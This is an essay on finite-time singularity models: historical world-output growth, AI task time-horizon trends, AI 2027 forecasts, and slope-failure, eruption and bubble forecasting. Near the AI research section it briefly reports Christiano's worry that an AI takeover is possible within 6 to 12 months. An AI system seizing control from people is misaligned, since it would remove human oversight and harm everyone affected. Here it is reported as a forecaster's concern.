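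The economist Brad DeLong produced the first output series of this length in 1998, using a different method. He found that in data from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each additional percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship to the previous million years. He also added a factor of four to growth between 1800 and 2000, because ordinary statistics miss many improvements in the quality and variety of goods. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls DeLong's estimates plausible but does not analyze them in detail.

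DeLong's method shows income rising from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison's shows it falling from $467 to $453. Roodman allows for such uncertainty by giving the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

### Roodman's equation

With Y for GWP in billions of dollars, the model is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

where dY is the change in output over a very short time dt.

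| Term | Meaning | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| sY^(1+B) | growth from reinvested output | s = 0.000147, B = 0.55 |
| δY | gain or loss at a constant percentage rate | δ = −0.003% a year |
| σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW | random shocks | σ = 0.0046 |

The first term alone gives the general equation of 1960, with B in place of 1/k. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and follows a simple hyperbola if B is 1. With B at 0.55, doubling output raises the growth rate by 47 percent, and each doubling takes about 32 percent of the time left until the singularity. The second term represents losses such as forgotten knowledge. Its fitted value is so small that it could easily be zero.

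In the third term, dW is one step of a random walk. The steps average zero and are independent, so ups and downs partly cancel, and the typical total after a hundred years is only ten times that after one year. The expression in front of dW sets how strongly each step moves output. Roodman chose this expression mainly because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that the model may therefore get the size of historical shocks wrong.

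The shocks affect all later growth. A plague that lowers output also lowers the growth rate, because that rate depends on output, while an early invention raises both. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BC. In one, output reached infinity by 3000 BC, and in some others it was still finite in AD 5000.

To solve the equation, Roodman works with 1/Y^B, which falls in a straight line to zero if there are no shocks or losses. With shocks, it fluctuates on the way down, but less and less as it nears zero. Financial economists use an equation of this form, so formulas for its probabilities already exist. Roodman chooses the constants that make the series of output figures most probable, calculating the probability of each figure from the one before.

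### A chance of 1 in 10⁶⁹

Starting from the output of 2019, the fitted equation gives a median explosion year of 2047, so half of all simulated histories reach infinity by then. The median has a 95 percent margin of 16 years either way. Even if the constants were known exactly, random shocks would make individual histories vary, with nine out of ten exploding between about 2039 and 2059.

In Roodman's model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He had hoped that adding randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but it hardly did. He interprets the infinity as a sign of instability and doesn't expect output to become infinite.

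The probability is so small because output in this equation can only go to infinity or decay towards zero. It decays when it is so low that losses exceed reinvestment. With the fitted constants, that happens below about $69 million a year, the subsistence income of some 170,000 people. Random shocks would have to shrink the 2019 world economy about a millionfold to reach that level. The model rules out by assumption the most ordinary alternatives, in which growth settles at 2 percent a year or output levels off.

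Roodman notes that his simulations include random shocks and parameter error but not uncertainty about the model's structure. Suppose a reader thinks the equation has a 90 percent chance of continuing to hold, and expects no explosion if it doesn't. The reader's probability of no explosion is then 10 percent, and the figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ makes no noticeable difference.

The result also changes enormously with the choice of data:

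| Data | B | Median explosion year | Probability of no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 (Roodman's preference) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Output from 10,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ |
| Output from 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Output from 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 5 × 10⁻¹³⁹ |
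| Population from 10,000 BC | 0.56 | 2175 | 7 × 10⁻⁸³ |
| Income per person from 10,000 BC | 1.70 | 2028 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 divides the probability by about 10⁸⁴. Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, yet the equation gives a higher probability to infinite population than to infinite output. The predicted dates also contradict one another. Output is population times income per person, so if income per person became infinite in 2028, output would too. Roodman warns that the equation suits population and income per person less well than output, but these cases show that a plainly wrong model can produce a probability close to certainty.

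### Testing the model on its own data

Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted later output from earlier data. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he fitted the model only to the figures before that date and simulated the output that might follow. If the model were right, the actual outputs should be spread evenly over the range of simulated ones, with no pattern from one date to the next.

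Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model's data by then included the earlier industrial growth. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations. With 14 independent results, three in a row above the 90th percentile would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

Growth rates show a similar pattern. The last column below gives the average growth rate, without shocks, at which Roodman's final equation takes output through the same range:

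| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.38% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 1973–1990 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1990–2019 | 3.5% | 4.9% |

A jump to a faster rate followed by fairly steady growth would easily produce such long runs of errors in one direction, while independent shocks to a single law rarely would. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

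The last rows also resemble the history of population before it left its curve. The growth rate of output was highest between 1950 and 1973 and has been lower since, although the economy is now several times larger. At 2019 output, the reinvestment term gives growth of about 7 percent a year, more than twice the actual rate. On a typical path starting in 2019, output is about two-thirds larger by 2026, compared with only 22 percent larger if it had kept growing at the 2019 rate.

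New data have already pushed back the predicted date of the explosion. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median year was 2031, or 2022 with DeLong's data. Adding nineteen more years of figures moved the median from 2031 to 2047, so the singularity was still almost as far away as before. Johansen and Sornette's date for population had moved later in the same way. Errors in the ancient figures matter less here, since raising or lowering all of them within their margins of error moves the median only to 2043 or 2050.

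### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He used DeLong's output series, replaced its oldest population figures and extended it back to 2 million BC. One version of the model adds four exponential curves. The slowest dominates at first, and each faster one takes over when it has grown large enough. The sum differs from the data by 1.8 percent on average.

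Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola misses by 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. The exponentials fit better partly because they have eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three.

One of the four curves, with a doubling time of 58 years, seems to serve only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore prefers to combine two modes of size x and y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

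where the constant a sets how sudden the change is. With a = 1 the modes simply add up. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change to industry. Three modes are then enough:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|
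| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Output has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, explains that the observed doubling time was about fifteen years because the change to industry is still under way. If so, growth should still be speeding up. Farming and industry count equally in 2020, so growth should be halfway between their rates, or about 5.5 percent. Roodman's data show 2.9 percent for 2019. DeLong's allowance for better goods would raise that to about 3.6 percent, still well below Hanson's figure.

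Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth. The first result is impressive, but Hanson chose the form of the model after seeing the whole century.

Hanson assumes the next mode will speed up growth about as much as earlier ones did. Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 9 and 16 days for the next mode. Its start date is much less certain. If the industrial mode ended after as many doublings of output as earlier modes, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120.

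Two transitions are too few to establish a pattern. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes only that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* finds no strong reason to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern, but still treats the projection as a reasonable best guess.

### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps?

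*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that the ancient figures are too unreliable to distinguish Roodman's account of history from Hanson's. Its author, Garfinkel, also ran a regression on the population estimates up to 1700 to find how strongly growth depended on size. The exponent, which corresponds to Roodman's B, was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both exponential growth and curves that reach infinity. So even if the figures are taken at face value, those for almost all of history don't show whether growth was heading toward a singularity.

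The case for separate jumps therefore depends largely on what historians know about how people lived. Garfinkel points out that nomadic hunters could not accumulate much capital, and that farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles. Each way of life may have had its own upper limit on growth. DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, estimates that technology grew less than 3 percent per century before the year 200 and 8 percent per century from 800 to 1600, and that it grows 2 percent per year today. If these figures are right, growth sped up before industrialization, but the later speedup was about ten times as large.

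Paul Christiano replied that a history of three exponentials needs more constants, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that removing the unreliable figures helps both sides, because it removes evidence for early acceleration but also the slow growth of the Middle Ages, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth curve. After 1500, when the data are better, the growth rate rose over several centuries, and Christiano thinks three exponentials fit those centuries very badly. Garfinkel answered that a single transition could easily take a few centuries, and that even the world totals for 1500 to 1800 are partly guesses.

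Some archaeological evidence supports gradual change. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* quotes a report that many archaeologists now attribute apparent "revolutions" to gaps in the record or to changing conditions. Excavators in Jordan, for example, found a 20,000-year-old settlement full of objects typical of much later sites.

Roodman also responded in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, saying that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above zero leads to infinity. He criticised the debate for judging curves by eye, because any curve fits if nobody specifies what errors to expect. A model with explicit random shocks can fail a test, as his did. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, possibly all of them in the past.

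### What the models imply for the next fifty years

The disagreement about the past is small compared with the disagreement about the future. The table shows how much world output would grow between 2026 and 2076:

| Assumption | Output in 2076 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2.5% a year | 3.4 times |
| Hanson's four exponentials, no new mode | 10 times |
| Hanson's preferred model, no new mode | 24 times |
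| Hanson's preferred model, new mode before 2076 | several million times larger each year once the new mode dominates |
| Roodman's model, median | infinite around 2047 |

Roodman argues that Hanson's approach also leads to a singularity if the sequence of modes never ends. If each mode is about 150 times as fast as the last and has the same number of doublings, it lasts about 1/150 as long, so infinitely many modes fit into a finite time. For example, a mode in which output doubled ten times, once every two weeks, would last 20 weeks, and the next would last less than a day. Hanson doubts that the sequence could continue forever and expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

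Averaging the models' forecasts doesn't help someone who is unsure which model is right. Roodman points out that giving the hyperbolic model even a tiny weight makes expected future output infinite. The result is the same whether the weight is 50 percent or one in a million, so the average can't be used to judge how seriously to take the model.

Future growth rates will be more informative. Roodman's equation requires growth to rise well above its recent rate soon, so each further decade of growth near 3 percent counts against it. Hanson's next growth mode is harder to rule out, because it could remain a tiny part of the economy until just before it dominates it. In his illustration, the new mode raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

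## Curves of AI progress that reach infinity

In Kremer's model, growth accelerates only while extra output produces extra people, and with them extra inventors. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that AI could restore this feedback, and credited most of the good ideas in the argument to Paul Christiano. In Alexander's account, the feedback broke once families became smaller, because extra money then went into machines, which don't invent anything, so the doubling time of the world economy stopped falling in about 1960. If AI could do research, extra money would again produce extra researchers, and growth could head for infinity even if the AI were hardly smarter than people.

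Alexander called the argument very speculative and expected some other bottleneck to appear eventually. The number of researchers kept rising after 1960 because a growing share of people went into research, so the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas may explain the end of acceleration just as well as slower population growth does. That share can't exceed 100 percent, and a human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but neither limit applies to copies of a program.

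Whether the restored feedback reaches infinity depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation, dA/dt = gNA^φ, let A now stand for the quality of AI software and N for the amount of research labour. Suppose that AIs do all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. N is then proportional to A, so

dA/dt = cA^(1+φ)

where c is a constant. A reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is above zero. But researchers also need chips to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour raises research output by only 41 percent. The exponent falls to ½ + φ, so φ must be above one-half. Buying more chips with the money that AI earns would relax this condition, but only as fast as factories could make them.

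### The length of tasks that AI can finish

Nobody can measure A directly. The most common substitute comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from this human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent.

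The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its newest measurements, which use longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about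 a work week, and the horizon doubles about every 110 days (3.6 months).

The doubling time has therefore almost halved, as it would on a curve heading for infinity. But most of the drop may have been a one-time change. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* already put growth at about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. It attributed the faster pace to heavy spending on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth has not slowed yet, but it doesn't seem to have sped up further. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbola.

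The latest models matter most for the shape of the curve, but their time horizons are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR's earlier task set contained few tasks that long. Recent models' horizons are also more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older ones by less. Such a mistake makes exponential growth look faster than exponential.

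The unit of measurement can also create a bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if AIs improved steadily, their progress would seem to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards.

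### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described how AI might become superhuman within a few years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. One of their forecasting methods was to extend METR's trend to the point where AI could replace the best human programmers.

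The method allowed for an exponential trend and for one that its authors called "superexponential", in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last. Many superexponential curves stay finite, but this one does not. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6/0.1 = 60 months

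The curve is the general equation of 1960, N = K/(t_s − t)^k, with k at about 6.6. It bends much less sharply than von Foerster's hyperbola, so it resembles an exponential for longer:

| Months from start | Growth with constant 6-month doublings | Growth with each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 24 | 16-fold | 29-fold |
| 36 | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 48 | 256-fold | 40,000-fold |
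| 60 | 1,024-fold | infinite |

An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because nothing physical would have to be infinite. It would mean that an AI succeeds half the time at tasks of any length. Someone who can manage a ten-year project can probably manage a twenty-year one, so the later doublings may require few new skills. This is a reasonable argument that the horizon will rise sharply at some level of ability, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the one before, or that doubling times have already begun to shrink.

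The computational physicist titotal (2025) argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the forecast depended more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data. The example above shows how this can happen. Suppose the target is a task that takes a person a work year of 2,000 hours. With shrinking doubling times, an AI that starts with a horizon of one hour reaches the target in 41 months, and one that starts with a horizon of one second reaches it in 55 months. The second AI's starting horizon is 3,600 times shorter, yet it arrives only 14 months later. With constant doubling times, it would arrive almost six years later.

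The chosen percentage matters far more. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the one before, the singularity comes after 120 months, and if each takes 15 percent less, it comes after 40. Yet the first three doublings take 17.1 months in the first case and 15.4 in the second, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found several mistakes, and offered a $500 bounty for them, but they did not think the criticism overturned their main conclusion. Lifland had given the superexponential trend a 45 percent probability before accounting for AI's help with research. He also defended publishing the least bad model available, because critics can then examine the forecaster's reasoning. This is a good reason to publish a model, but it does not make the model's curve more believable. *The practical value of flawed models*, which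 supports such models in principle, reports a rerun of the forecast with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero.

Early results also fell short of the curve. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80 percent reliability. A commenter replied that AI 2027's superexponential line reached 4 hours at the end of that year, which would have required more than three doublings in under five months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that progress on their numerical measures had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and later revised that figure to 75 percent.

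### From a fitted curve to a causal model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced the model in December 2025. The new one represents research as a process with inputs. AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, and both speed up later AI progress. Any runaway growth should come from this feedback, although the model still uses time horizons to set how capable an AI must be to automate coding. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 with new data on those horizons.

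By August 2026 the forecasters themselves saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

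Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, it would take 18 months. The shape of the curve hardly matters here because full automation is only about four doublings away.

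The August version also accounts for the training an AI needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast acceleration less likely. If training always takes at least some fixed time, progress can't reach infinity in a finite time, just as the delay between birth and parenthood prevents population from doing so.

### The forecast of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher roughly as an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

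Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

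Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and dated the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extended | late 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per benchmark point, which itself rises steadily | July or December 2027 |
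| Staff's own reports of their speed-up, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | 2027 |
| The group's causal model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four are extrapolations that don't require anything to become infinite. Even the third, which is superexponential, stays finite at every benchmark score. Only the last two model the feedback, and Davidson's result assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone. The case for 2027 therefore doesn't depend on any curve having a singularity.

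The February date deserves less weight than its detailed model might suggest. In August, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate corrects the model's constants but not its equations, so it can't remove structural error. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

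*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall pace of progress would be a large effect. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only software speeds up, it must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on labour and experiments, and if they matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate of the required labour speedup to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 12 times in informal polls.

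Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures implausible. Under the same kind of model, if AI made researchers even 7 times faster, Anthropic would do better to lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40 percent of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments. Doubling the growth rate of that computing power would speed up overall progress 1.24 times with no extra help from AI.

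Neither survey settles the matter, since both were informal and the companies may differ. Tadepalli also objects that METR measured AI's effect on AI research, so its report gives little reason to think that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to superhuman ability in other fields, where data may be slow to collect. Christiano, whose ideas Alexander had credited in 2019, is much more worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

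### Telling the two kinds of growth apart

A direct test compares growth rates instead of levels. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, which proposes population history as a pattern for AI, plots one divided by the growth rate against time. Exponential growth gives a horizontal line. Any curve of the form K/(t_s − t)^k gives a straight line that falls to zero at the singular date, so the test doesn't require knowing k in advance.

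The doubling time of METR's horizon serves the same purpose. If it was 135 days in mid-2025 and each doubling then took 10 percent less time than the one before, it should have been about 80 days by November 2026. METR reported 110 days, which suggests a weaker acceleration or none, though METR changed its tasks during that period and its figure averages over many models.

Suppose the horizon is now one work week and doubles in 3.6 months:

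| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in 12 months | 10 work weeks | 14 work weeks |
| Horizon in 24 months | 102 work weeks | about 1,400 work weeks |
| Horizon in 36 months | about 1,000 work weeks | infinite |
| Doubling time in 12 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |

A year from now the horizons would differ by a factor of only 1.4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. A fall in the doubling time from 3.6 to 2.4 months should therefore be easier to detect than the difference in horizon length. But METR would need many tasks that take people months, and would have to find out how long people take to do them.

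Tasks with checkable answers may also give the wrong curve for research as a whole. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's horizon with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal horizons. A constant ratio would not affect the shape of the curve, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October. Four months is too short to establish a trend.

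The causal models also predict that, if AI drives the acceleration, the speed-up should keep growing as AI improves, even if computing power for experiments grows no faster than before. A one-off expansion of that computing power would raise progress to a faster but steady pace. METR's comparison of two average speeds at Anthropic fits both explanations. To tell them apart, outsiders would need repeated measurements of the pace of progress, along with data on the company's spending on experiments, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

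## When trend models forecast well and when they fail

Some engineers who monitor unstable mountainsides use the date of a singularity to estimate when a slope will collapse. They have the frequent measurements that AI forecasters still lack. A slope often creeps faster and faster for days or weeks before it collapses. If one divided by the slope's speed, plotted against time, falls in a straight line, extending that line to zero gives an estimate of the collapse date.

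### The hyperbolic equation on a hillside

Fukuzono (1985), in *A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall*, describes large model slopes of loam and sand that stood under artificial rain until they collapsed. Instruments recorded how far the surface had moved. In the last stage, the acceleration rose as a power of the speed:

dv/dt = av^α

Here v is the speed downhill, and a and α are constants. In the experiments, α was usually between 1.5 and 2.2. If α is 2 and a equals 1/C, this is the equation dN/dt = N²/C with speed in place of population, and its solution is

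1/v = (t_s − t)/C

Suppose a slope moves 10 millimetres a day at first and 20 millimetres a day ten days later. One divided by its speed has halved in ten days, so it will reach zero after ten more:

| Day | Speed (mm per day) | 1/speed | Distance moved since day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.050 | 14 cm |
| 15 | 40 | 0.025 | 28 cm |
| 19 | 200 | 0.005 | 60 cm |
| One hour before day 20 | 4,800 | 0.0002 | 1.2 m |

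An hour before the singularity, the slope is moving at only 20 centimetres an hour. Engineers want to predict when the ground gives way, so the equation only has to hold until then, not as the speed approaches infinity.

The feedback that speeds up the slope is also better understood than the one between people and inventions. Lei and Sornette (2026) explain in *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* that small cracks grow, multiply and begin to interact, while the load shifts to other parts of the rock. Damage therefore causes further damage until the whole slope breaks.

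The line is straight only if α is 2. If α is 1.5, one divided by the speed falls as the square of the time left. A line through the points at 20 and 10 days before failure then reaches zero 3.3 days after the second point, instead of 10. If α is 2.2, the line reaches zero almost three days too late. Fukuzono therefore proposed a second graph, equivalent to plotting one divided by the percentage growth rate of the speed. It gives a straight line for any α above 1, just as the growth-rate test for AI progress works for any k. But it requires the acceleration as well as the speed, and small errors in speed can produce large errors in acceleration.

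In 1988 the geologist Barry Voight proposed the same relation for volcanoes, replacing the distance moved with the number of earthquakes or the deformation of the ground. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, showed in hindsight how forecasters might have used it for two episodes of lava-dome growth at Mount St Helens and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt in Alaska.

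### Hits and false alarms

Some forecasts made in advance have been correct. Rose and Hungr, in *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, report predictions of three large slope failures, of 1 to 18 million cubic metres, between two weeks and three months ahead. These successes are impressive, but we can't tell from them how often the same method would predict a collapse that never comes.

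Most tests have another weakness. *A reliability evaluation of four landslide failure forecasting methods* notes that researchers have mainly tried these methods on past landslides, using all the measurements up to the collapse. The last measurements are the most informative, but they leave the least time to evacuate. *When is a rock slope going to fail?*, which describes work on the Hochvogel, an Alpine mountain with a wide crack through its summit, adds that no forecast is possible until a lasting acceleration begins.

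In *Performance of the 'material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations*, Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2016) ran an automatic version of the method on long earthquake records from volcanoes in Mexico, Réunion and Java, which included 64 periods of unrest before eruptions. The method found the right time for half of the eruptions in hindsight and for 36 percent in real time. It also included criteria for judging whether a forecast was reliable, and 83 percent of the forecasts that met them succeeded. Together, the 36 and 83 percent figures imply that forecasts met the criteria for fewer than half of the eruptions. A volcanologist could therefore trust a forecast that met the criteria, but the absence of one did not mean that no eruption was coming.

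The usual method fits a line to the inverse of the measured speeds, and inverting them adds an error. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, simulated 200 accelerating sequences that all ended on day 1,000. In the last third of the period, the standard fit gave too early a date for every sequence. To see why, suppose the true speed is 2 and a measurement can be off by 1 in either direction. The inverse should be 0.5, but readings of 1 and 3 give inverses of 1.0 and 0.33, which average 0.67. The error is largest for the slow early speeds, so the line starts too high, falls too steeply and reaches zero too soon. For an eruption of Etna in 1989, the standard fit often gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made. Fitting the speeds directly largely removed the bias in the simulations, though the date for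 Etna was still too early. Inverse plots of population carry a similar risk, because the oldest figures are the least certain.

Two landslides illustrate the difference between warning of a collapse and predicting its date. Lei and Sornette (2026), in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, went through both records day by day, using only the data available at each point. At Preonzo in Switzerland, where 210,000 cubic metres of rock fell in May 2012, the authorities evacuated the area in time by relying on thresholds for the slope's speed, not on a fitted singularity. The fitted dates changed erratically for weeks and settled near the actual date only in the final day.

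At Veslemannen in Norway, officials issued 16 red alarms between 2014 and 2019, and people repeatedly left the danger zone. The slope collapsed after the sixteenth alarm. The alarms show how often a slope can speed up and then settle down. Rain and thawing ground set this one moving in late summer and autumn, and most of these episodes ended by themselves. These alarms also came from speed thresholds and expert judgement, so they don't measure how accurate the hyperbolic method is. In the warning system that Lei and Sornette propose, a fitted singular date can support an alarm but can't trigger one.

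In the study of creep, Lei and Sornette looked for an earlier signal. After a disturbance such as heavy rain, a slope usually slows down before it speeds up. In laboratory samples, landslides and glaciers, the time from the disturbance to failure was about 1.53 times the time to the slowest point, over durations that differed by a factor of 100,000. A relation that looks tight over such a range can still be too imprecise for planning an evacuation. At Veslemannen the slowest point came after 9 days, so the rule predicts failure after 14 days, but the slope failed after 22. The count also starts from the last large burst of movement before the collapse, which nobody could have known was the last at the time. Lei and Sornette accept that forecasters would have to restart the count after each new burst and that false alarms are inevitable.

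### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

Didier Sornette, who co-wrote the 2001 study that dated the population singularity to 2052, has also applied the method to financial markets. If investors buy because others are buying, a rising price attracts more buyers, and its growth can become faster than exponential. The fitted curve has the same kind of accelerating wave as the population curve, and its singular date is supposed to be the most probable time for the bubble to end, either in a crash or in a gentler levelling off.

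Starting in 2009, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich tested this with forecasts written in advance. Each week they scanned thousands of price series, chose those with the strongest pattern and calculated a range of likely end dates for each. They published a digital fingerprint of each forecast, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the document, and released the forecast months later. The fingerprint prevented them from rewriting a forecast or hiding a failure, and the delay kept traders from acting on the forecast.

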